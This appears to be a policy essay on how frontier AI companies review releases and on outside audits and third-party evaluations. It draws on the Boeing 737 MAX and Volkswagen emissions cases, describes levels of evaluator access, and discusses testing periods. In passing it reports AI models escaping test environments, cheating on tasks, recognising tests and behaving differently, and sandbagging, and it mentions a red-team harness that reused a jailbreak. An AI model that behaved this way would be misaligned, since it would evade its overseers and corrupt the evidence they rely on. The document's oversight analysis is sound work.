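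OpenAI requires reviews between research, staff use and release, and they rely on different evidence because each stage has different protections. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, since it doesn't think it can yet trust a model's alignment alone to prevent harm. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives three reasons for being especially strict at this stage: the models haven't finished their safety training and reviews, some research uses very large groups of agents (10,000 in one mathematics project), and the agents take a huge number of actions that no person checks individually.

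Once OpenAI's staff start using a model for ordinary work, isolation no longer protects the company. Before then, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. Some tests replay records of employees' coding sessions to see what the new model would do. Before public release, the company runs more safety tests and re-examines the alerts from internal use. Outside testers also test its most capable models.

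The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves some discretion over which decisions the group sees. There is some evidence that the process affects releases. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards was taking longer.

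OpenAI also made it easier to stop a running model. In the September escape, its staff received the alert quickly but took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A central system called the Control Room can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This doesn't help if the staff on duty think the run can continue, as they did after the June alert.

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was an early check of this kind, and the company's August 2026 risk report has a section on its review process before internal deployment. Anthropic includes the process in its analysis of misaligned models in high-stakes settings. It belongs there because a misaligned model inside the company could tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

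Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic mostly reviews decisions to use models internally after it has made them. If it finds that an internal model may pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its next risk report must also discuss whether earlier decisions to use such models internally still look reasonable. These reviews should help the company learn from mistakes, but problems could arise inside it during those 30 days.

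### Three lines of defence

Many industries divide risk management into three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that AI companies do the same. The first line is the people who build and run the product and are responsible for the risks they create. The second is specialists, such as a safety or compliance team, who set rules, give advice and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. Internal auditors are employees but are independent of management and report to the board.

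In the Opus 4.5 decision, the researchers who trained the model would be the first line. The Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Stress Testing team were closest to the second, because they advised the executives who made the decision. An internal auditor would have checked whether the critics saw all the evidence, whether the executives received the criticism before deciding, and whether the promised protections were working after the launch. The auditor would not have voted on the release or repeated the biology tests, and would have reported to the directors without going through the chief executive.

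In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that internal auditors could find risk controls that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and be a contact for whistleblowers. Informing the board matters most for release decisions, because a board that hears only from management is unlikely to know what management has missed.

Auditors might have caught a failure in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. The company first released models with these filters in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, until April 2026, the filters didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned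 off both the blocking and the logging, so the company had no record of flagged conversations to review.

Testing the model would not have revealed this, because the model and the filters could both work correctly while the contractors' traffic bypassed the filters. An auditor could have found the problem by listing every route to the model, sending a harmless test request through each one and checking whether a record appeared. But an auditor who didn't know about the contractor platforms, or who accepted the safety team's list of routes, would have missed it too.

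Internal audit has other weaknesses. Auditors need enough technical knowledge to understand what they are checking, and few people who haven't helped to build the systems have it. The auditors also depend on the company for their pay. A clean audit could even do harm if the directors took it as proof that a model was safe, when it showed only that staff had followed the procedures. Schuett acknowledges that better risk governance of this kind might not be enough, but considers it an obvious first step. That seems right, especially since it would cost a frontier developer very little compared with training a model.

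Both companies have parts of a third line. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, and about once a year it hires an outside firm to check whether it followed the main procedures. The firm doesn't check whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk were correct, and the policy doesn't require the internal reviewers to report to the board. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework provides for continuing legal and compliance reviews and for an assessment of the framework at least every 12 months. OpenAI's legal department helps decide what that assessment considers, so the assessment is closer to the second line than to an independent audit.

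### Staff who think the company is wrong

Employees can often see a problem before an auditor or director does. They need a way to report it that doesn't go through the person responsible, and protection from punishment if they use it.

Anthropic lets staff report possible violations of its policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't answer to that officer. The company promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must tell the board promptly if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk. Anthropic (2026) also publishes a separate policy on these reports and on retaliation.

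Employees can only object to what they know about, so Anthropic gives the complete risk report to at least 200 of them and a minimally redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received the complete report. Anthropic restricted access because some of the information was very sensitive and the company was growing. The change is understandable, but fewer people can now notice when the full report contradicts what they see in their own work.

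Contracts can keep employees quiet after they leave. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Anthropic's policy now rules out non-disparagement terms that would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns or revealing that such terms exist.

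Any OpenAI employee can also propose that the company publicly disclose a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. This covers incidents that have already happened. To prevent one, an employee may need to challenge the leaders who approve the release, and protections are weakest for employees who do that. At Anthropic, the possible recipients of a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct must include a board member. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive, who makes the release decision together with that officer.

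## Why is the company's own judgement not enough?

Safety reviewers, internal auditors and whistleblowers can all improve a release decision, but they work for the company making the decision. Three arguments support involving outsiders too. The company gains from a release while other people bear part of the harm. Outsiders can't verify safety claims that rest on secret evidence. And a team that designs its own tests will probably leave out dangers it hasn't thought of. An outsider may solve only one of these problems.

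### Who gains and who is harmed

Suppose a company expects to earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model now instead of waiting for better safeguards. Releasing early carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, but the company could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt. Its expected loss is $200 million, so releasing early looks profitable. The total expected loss, including the harm to others, is $1 billion, twice the company's extra earnings. The executives could be honest and careful and still make a choice that is bad for everyone else.

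This example leaves out the benefits to users, which can also be larger than the company's revenue. A company that ignored its effects on others could therefore sometimes be too cautious. But competition mostly pushes companies towards release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to test less, or to approve a model early, so the company can meet its launch date.

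Companies have selfish reasons to be careful, since an accident could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. But some of the damage would fall on their rivals. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which set back an entire industry. An outside checker can correct for a company's incentives only if it doesn't share them, so it matters who pays auditors.

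### Claims that nobody outside can check

Even an honest company with excellent tests has trouble proving that its model is safe. Readers of a system card often can't tell exactly how the company ran a test, whether the result applies to real use, or whether the company softened or left out bad results. Withholding some details is justified because they could help attackers.

Secrecy also hurts careful companies, through what economists call adverse selection. If customers can't tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, a careless developer can make the same safety claims at a lower cost.

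Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by examining a company's confidential records and publishing a conclusion that investors can use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do this for AI. Such an auditor needs access to the evidence and a reputation for honesty, but doesn't need better ideas than the company's staff.

### Shared blind spots

Close-knit teams are prone to groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. But a team can have blind spots even if everyone speaks freely. It won't write a test for a kind of misuse that none of its members has thought of.

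How much an outsider helps depends on whether the outsider misses the same things. Suppose the company's test misses a danger 20% of the time and an outside test misses it 30% of the time. The chance that both miss it is:

P(both miss) = P(company misses) × P(outsider misses, given that the company missed)

If the errors are independent, the last term is simply 30%, so both miss the danger 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. If the outsider misses everything the company misses, the last term is 100% and the result is 20%, the same as with no outsider at all. For 100 dangers, the possibilities look like this:

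| How the errors are related | Share of the company's 20 misses that the outsider also misses | Dangers that both miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 30% | 6 |
| Partly overlapping | 60% | 12 |
| Fully overlapping | 100% | 20 |

A different test can therefore be more useful than a better one. If an outsider runs an improved version of the company's own test and misses only 10 of the 100 dangers, but the company missed the same 10, all 10 go undetected. Only 6 go undetected when the outsider uses a worse but independent test.

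An outsider who repeats the company's method adds little protection against blind spots, because repeating a test can't find a danger that the test was never designed to detect. Repetition is still a reasonable way to check whether the company reported its results correctly. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), it can reveal coding errors, biased scoring and results that depend on small changes in a prompt.

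Two tests of an AI model probably can't be fully independent, even when they differ. A model that recognises both as tests may behave well in both. Outsiders also rely on information from the company, as METR did when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. But outsiders who know what the company has already tested can look for dangers elsewhere, which might bring the combined miss rate below 6%.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

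The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf whether parts of a plane's design meet FAA rules. These employees still work for the company that wants the plane approved. The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had let MCAS act on a single sensor's readings, and pilots were largely unaware that the system existed.

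*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator. The pilot called the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

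Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus plane, and the programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Boeing planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. In 2013, a Boeing employee representing the FAA agreed to this plan. When Boeing surveyed employees in this role in 2016, 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

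The OIG, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the international aviation experts of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reached a similar conclusion. It noted that most aviation authorities delegate work to industry, and that this doesn't make flying less safe if the regulator stays involved. The certification system had contributed to an excellent safety record, with about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the plane at low speed. Hours later, Boeing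 asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.

An outsider can have legal power and still rely on the company's judgement of the danger. Even after the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

The comparison with AI has limits. The FAA had detailed design rules to apply, while AI testers have few agreed technical standards. An engineer could also see from the design that MCAS relied on one sensor, and one of Boeing's FAA representatives questioned this in 2015, but nobody can find a dangerous tendency in an AI model from a diagram of its parts.

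Boeing had the alarming simulator result, so an outsider with access to its records could have found it, but an AI company may have no such result. The comparison works better for failures where staff had already seen warning signs, as some of OpenAI's had before the Hugging Face breach.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Unlike the FAA, which lacked information, the regulators who tested Volkswagen's diesel cars had the wrong test. Before going on sale in the United States, a new car had to meet limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants. In the official test, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a published driving pattern.

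Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised this pattern, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. During the test, the car's emission controls worked properly. On the road, the software turned them down, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* lists steering wheel position and air pressure among the clues the software used. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with such software, from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

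In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. They drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres, according to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* They also tested two of the cars in a laboratory to compare the results. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the project award was only about $69,000.

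The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the nonprofit that commissioned the work, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. The researchers were not looking for cheating when they began.

An outsider could have repeated the official test many times without finding the problem, because the software would have detected the test each time. The road measurements revealed the problem because they used a different method.

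They didn't prove that Volkswagen was cheating, however. The researchers had no power to demand an answer from the company, but American regulators did. The regulators ran more tests and asked increasingly detailed questions, while Volkswagen employees gave them misleading explanations for over 18 months. The company admitted cheating in September 2015. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the independent researchers with raising the question that led to the investigation.

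AI models that behave better when they recognise a test resemble Volkswagen's cars. But Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so the problem can arise in an honest company. The cars' software also failed to detect the road test, and a more capable AI model might detect an outsider's test too.

The road researchers also had an easier job than AI testers. They could measure the pollutants directly and compare them with a legal limit, while no instrument measures how dangerous a model is. The cars were already on sale, so the researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test them, but outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. The Volkswagen case therefore supports independent testing after release more directly than testing before it.

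### The case against outside checks

The most common objection to outside testing is that outsiders know less. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a company's own teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders' methods vary in quality. It also says few people combine expertise in a field such as biology with skill at getting a model to show what it can do.

An independent outsider who misses 30% of dangers is worse than the company at finding them, but still catches 14 of the 20 that the company missed. An outsider with so little access that they miss 90% catches only 2. Poorly informed outsiders may also raise false alarms that waste the company's time. The objection is therefore strong against rushed tests with little access, but much weaker against well-informed ones. According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government testers have found safety problems before release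 that developers then fixed.

Outsiders might also leak secrets. Each person who receives dangerous research results or a model without safeguards is another target for thieves. Companies can reduce this risk by letting only a few auditors examine the most sensitive material, on company premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers.

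But unlike a set of accounts, an AI model can do harm while it is being tested. The summer's incidents included attacks that began during exercises an outside firm had built for Anthropic, and during tests at the British institute. The security objection remains strong when a company gives outsiders an unrestricted model to run on their own systems, but is weaker when auditors only read records inside the company.

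Checks can also delay useful releases, including some that protect people. If Anthropic had given defenders Mythos Preview a month later, attackers would have had another month to find the same flaws. Developers can avoid much of this delay by involving outsiders during training or internal use, and by giving defenders early access while testing continues. An audit of a company's general practices doesn't have to delay any particular release.

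Delay is a more serious problem when only some companies accept outside checks, because the careful ones lose time and money while their rivals go ahead. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and call for wide participation. Until participation is wide, this remains a strong objection to long waits that companies impose only on themselves.

The hardest objection to answer is that a weak check can make a company look safer than it is. The public often believes that a financial audit guarantees there is no fraud, although auditors promise much less. The FAA had approved the 737 MAX, and regulators had certified Volkswagen's diesels. An AI company could advertise a few days of limited testing as independent proof of safety.

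Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit reports should state how much confidence they justify, list their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. This would help careful readers, but a company could still quote only the favourable parts. METR honestly warned against treating its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust oversight, but many people will learn only that METR tested the model. More competent or better-protected testers wouldn't solve this problem, and a shallow check could be worse than none if directors or customers stop asking questions because of it.

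## What do outside testers do before a release, and on what terms?

Outside testers confirm a developer's results, test its safety claims with other methods, and supply expertise it lacks. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes these three jobs, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) has an example of each.

Outside testers can check a developer's test without repeating it. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI did this itself because few outsiders have the equipment for such large experiments. Over several weeks, outside reviewers examined its methods and records and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of them and published its reasons for rejecting others.

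Outside groups used their own methods to test GPT-5 for hacking, scheming, planning laboratory work and long autonomous tasks. Biologists tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only version. They scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice, and noted where it gave real help with a step and where it only summarised.

Most testers specialise. METR studies whether models can work alone on long tasks and automate AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming and sandbagging, and Irregular tests models' hacking ability. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology, partly with its Virology Capabilities Test. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs attacked the filters on Claude Opus 5. Not every outside tester is independent. Microsoft's red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) tested GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, but miclchen points out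 that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

Testing before release requires the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were done in partnership with the developers. The other three, all of Chinese models, had no company involvement. METR does evaluations of that kind only after release.

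### Three levels of access

Developers and testers have lacked a common way to describe what a tester receives. Charnock and colleagues propose one that covers access to the model, information about it and time. They combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Business days | What the tester can newly do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
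| AL1 ("black-box") | Answers, written reasoning, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, and a switch for the filters | The model's standing instructions, topics in its training data, a summary of internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 | Find dangers before release, and tell refusal from inability |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Fine-tuning, the probabilities of possible answers, and the filters' responses | Tool settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 | Train away refusals, measure rare answers directly, and aim attacks at weak points in the filters |
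| AL3 ("white-box") | The model's internal activity, and full access to the filters | Full internal reports and transcripts, and details of the training data | More than 20 | Search inside the model for hidden abilities, and check reported results against the records |

Without even AL1 access, testers have to wait for the public product. Its filters can hide the model's abilities, and its usage limits may prevent testers from running enough trials.

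The probabilities available at AL2 save testers a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time. A tester who can only ask questions and read answers has a 36% chance of never seeing it in 50 attempts (0.98^50). If the answer is short, a tester who can see the probabilities can find the 2% directly, without waiting for the answer to appear.

At AL3, testers can examine and change what happens inside the model. Researchers who did this with models with public weights found harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting had missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried these methods on a model with secret weights.

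They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the outside testers' results. They think companies could already offer AL2 without serious security risks.

Researchers don't all define the three access labels in the same way. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the labels but puts the model's raw written reasoning in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include it in AL1. A company that promises AL1 access should therefore say whether testers can read the reasoning.

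### What developers have actually allowed

In practice, testers have usually had much less than 20 business days. miclchen used an AI model, with spot checks, to collect the testing periods published up to April 2026, and METR's reports give newer ones. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, which versions of o3 it had supplied to testers. A dash in the table marks missing information.

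| Model and tester | What the tester received | Time | View of the reasoning | Payment | Control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 (METR) | Early checkpoints and the final candidate | 15 days | – | None | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (METR) | Early checkpoints | 3 weeks | Yes | None | OpenAI reviewed the report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (Apollo and Britain's AISI) | An early snapshot (AISI) | Under a week | – | – | – |
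| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 (METR) | A checkpoint, 15 days before METR's report | 2 weeks | Yes | None | Confidentiality agreement; OpenAI had to approve |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 (METR) | The final checkpoint and a version without guardrails | – | Yes | None | Confidentiality agreement; OpenAI had to approve |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 (METR) | Access over an online connection | 10 business days | Yes | None | Anthropic could edit; METR signed off |
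| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 (METR) | Access over an online connection | 10 business days | – | None | Anthropic could edit; METR signed off |

GPT-5 had the longest documented period of access. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the launch, or 20 business days if access lasted until then. At the other extreme, Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

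A short testing period can leave a tester with nothing useful to report. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second version two days later. It expected the necessary experiments to take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo was right not to give a verdict it couldn't support, but the case also shows that a developer can release a model before an outside tester has finished.

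Starting earlier gives testers more time, but with a less finished model. METR (2026) based its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and wrote them up on 23 September, almost seven weeks before publishing them. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. A tester who starts early would ideally get a few more days with the final version to check whether the conclusions still hold.

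OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or in credits for its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Some testers decline the offer. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and tokens.

The publication terms may matter more than the money. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published require the tester to get written approval before publishing. They also treat the terms of the agreement and the output of any unreleased version as confidential. Many of the most revealing tests use early checkpoints or helpful-only models, which the public never receives, so OpenAI can still control those results after the launch.

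OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR disclosed the approval requirement in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In the second report, METR added that companies have good reason to check for trade secrets. That is reasonable, but a right to remove specific details could protect those secrets without letting the developer block a conclusion.

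### METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5

Before METR evaluated Opus 5.5, two other evaluations had shown that Anthropic's models were becoming harder to test from outside. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, although it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR had hoped to find an upper limit on the model's abilities but couldn't, and said it would need more hard tasks to find one.

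For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) therefore relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on earlier trends. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of the team that tracks the models' research abilities. METR supplemented this with its own tests, including Sunlight, in which a model carries out open-ended research and writes a report.

METR published its evaluation of Opus 5.5 three weeks later, on 22 September, and called it preliminary. METR wanted to know whether AI had already dramatically sped up research at Anthropic, or would do so with the new model.

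METR tested the model on five tasks over the ten business days. One was the NanoGPT Speedrun, the fast-training contest. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests reasoning with a set of rated arguments. The two tasks complement each other because research requires both judgement about ideas and the ability to improve something with a measurable score.

Tasks like these help show what the new model could do for research, but giving it more tasks can't show whether AI had already sped up Anthropic's work. A tester needs evidence from the company's recent history for that, such as how fast its models were improving and how its staff spent their time. Anthropic holds most of that evidence.

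METR also said that it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it had not assessed the model's alignment.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers and that its internal measures showed no sustained, AI-driven doubling of its pace. It added that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". When it launched the model, Anthropic named METR and a group called Frontier Design among the outside testers. METR's work was not designed to verify Anthropic's conclusion, and findings can be consistent with a conclusion without testing it. The outside evidence therefore supports Anthropic's decision less than a reader of the summary might assume.

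METR later studied the same subject with much more internal information. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. This suggests that information from inside the company is more useful for this question than a few more days of testing, though it doesn't prove that the September evaluation was wrong.

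### AEF-1 and OpenAI's guidance

The AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Testers should have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are evaluating. Charnock and colleagues report that the standard also recommends giving testers, where relevant, the model's standing instructions and known weaknesses, information about its training, and the developer's own test results. If customers can fine-tune a model, testers should be able to as well.

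AEF-1 says that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for testing substantially novel systems. METR had half that time for Opus 5.5. Anthropic could argue that the model was only an upgrade of Opus 5, and so not substantially novel, but it also advertised the model as a major step up. AEF-1's wording allows either reading, so it does little to stop a developer in a hurry from giving testers less time.

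OpenAI has focused on how testers should run and report their tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published on 29 May, starts from the claim a test is meant to support. The claim determines the right harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry:

| Claim | Suitable harness |
| --- | --- |
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest set-up a capable user might realistically build |
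| One model is better than another | The same set-up, or the same fixed group of set-ups, for both |
| The safeguards can withstand an attack | The strongest set-up a realistic attacker might build |

A poor choice of test setup can change the result a lot. In hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. When the institute's experts attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.5, they used Codex to build a harness that reused one successful jailbreak across many requests. Typing in requests one at a time could have made the safeguards look much stronger.

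OpenAI also wants reports to include the cost of each success. If an attack works on 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford despite the low success rate.

Testers should then check whether something has distorted the score, such as cheating, refusals, sandbagging, broken tasks or answers the model saw in training. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successful attempts and METR stopped counting those that involved cheating. Apollo found no drop in GPT-5.5's scores when the model had a reason to underperform. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning, which showed awareness of an alignment test in 52% of those samples and none of the comparison samples, something the scores alone would not have revealed.

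This is good advice, and OpenAI supports it by telling testers how to get the best performance from its models and asking them to run at least a baseline test with Codex. That should reduce false negatives, but testers who rely on the developer's software and advice may also miss what the developer misses. They can limit this problem by adding their own methods to the Codex baseline.

OpenAI's guidance leaves out some important matters. It sets no minimum testing period, doesn't discuss the developer's power over publication, and doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment. AEF-1 covers some of what is missing, so a tester negotiating with a developer would do well to ask for both the guidance and AEF-1.

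### Security and staff time

Developers have real reasons to limit testers' access. Researchers have used the probabilities of a model's answers to work out details of its architecture. Testers who can fine-tune a model or study its filters learn how to defeat its protections, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Testers who work for several companies might also accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another.

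Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. They identify seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing its safety measures
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the test should have ended

Many of the remedies are ordinary security practice. A developer can give each tester only the access the test requires, log what the tester does and close the account on an agreed date. For grey-box and some white-box methods, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers send instructions through a controlled connection.

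Testers also have confidential material, such as private test questions. If a developer stores these questions, they could end up in the training data of its next model. OpenAI has therefore offered some testers an arrangement in which it keeps none of their data. More advanced tools could protect both sides, such as secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer where testers could examine a model without copying it. Enclaves still need to become more efficient for very large computations, and everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

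With these methods, fear of losing the weights is a poor reason to refuse AL2 access, but a better reason for caution about AL3, because someone who can see a model's internal activity may be able to reconstruct parts of it. The seven risks don't include a model breaking out of its own test, which happened at three organisations that summer. A controlled connection to the model doesn't prevent a breakout if the model's tools run on a badly isolated computer, so testers also need secure sandboxes.

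Staff time is a smaller obstacle. Someone at the developer has to set up access, answer questions and supervise the testers, and few people have experience with this. A shared standard could shorten negotiations, and one contact person could handle most requests. Charnock and colleagues also argue that companies already volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the burden. That argument is weak, because a company's willingness to allow a short, shallow test is little evidence that it would find a longer, deeper one worth the trouble.

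### Less time and not enough computing power

In July 2026, Axios reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Published testing periods only partly support this. METR had ten business days in September, compared with three weeks for GPT-5, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. But short tests were common earlier too. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Many developers and testers don't disclose how long their tests last, so the published periods may not be typical.

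Testers can now learn less in the same number of days, because testing newer models takes longer tasks and more tokens. Suppose a developer lets a tester use 500 million tokens a day. In ten days, the tester can make 500 attempts at 10 million tokens each, but only 50 at 100 million, or ten tries at each of five tasks. The tester can make many short attempts or a few long ones, and could miss a dangerous ability either way.

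Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection with other groups and quickly reach its usage limit. This is one of the easier problems to fix, since the developer sets the limit. Free tokens are also less useful if the connection is too slow for testers to use them before launch.

Harder tests also cost more to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that clients wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, with serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier developer suggested that its model could search for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper but reckless after the Hugging Face breach.

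Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, thinks short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all stem partly from testers' dependence on the companies. Developers give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". METR refuses payment, which protects it from one kind of pressure, but a developer that dislikes a report could still offer less access next time.

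## What would an audit of a whole company cover, and who would check the auditors?

A tester who examines one model for a few days learns little about the company that built it, even with good access. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors examine the whole company. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to work on policy at OpenAI. The same month, he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that argues for outside audits of leading AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

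In the proposed audit, the auditor checks whether the company's claims about safety and security are true, and also evaluates its systems and practices against laws, industry practice and the company's own policies. The evaluation matters because a careless company could pass the check on its claims by making only modest ones that are true.

An audit would cover four kinds of risk:

- misuse, such as cyberattacks or work on weapons
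- unintended behaviour, from deleting somebody's files to escaping human control
- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights or users' data
- harm that develops between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence or help with self-harm

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that did little harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. The frontier AI laws in California and New York leave out the last kind of risk on the list, and company policies cover it only partly. The list leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

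### Why a model can pass while the company fails

An auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still be wrong about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen, some of which occurred in 2026.

The auditor may examine the wrong model. An audit of GPT-5.6 Sol alone would not have covered the research prototype that also took part in the Hugging Face breach. Settings may also differ between platforms. Anyone who tested the public version of Anthropic's models before April 2026 could have found working filters against biological weapons, while the same filters were off on the platforms for contractors.

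Parts that seem safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with the same project when software chains many of its actions together. A company can protect its public product well but fail to secure the model's weights, and a thief who steals them can run the model without the filters.

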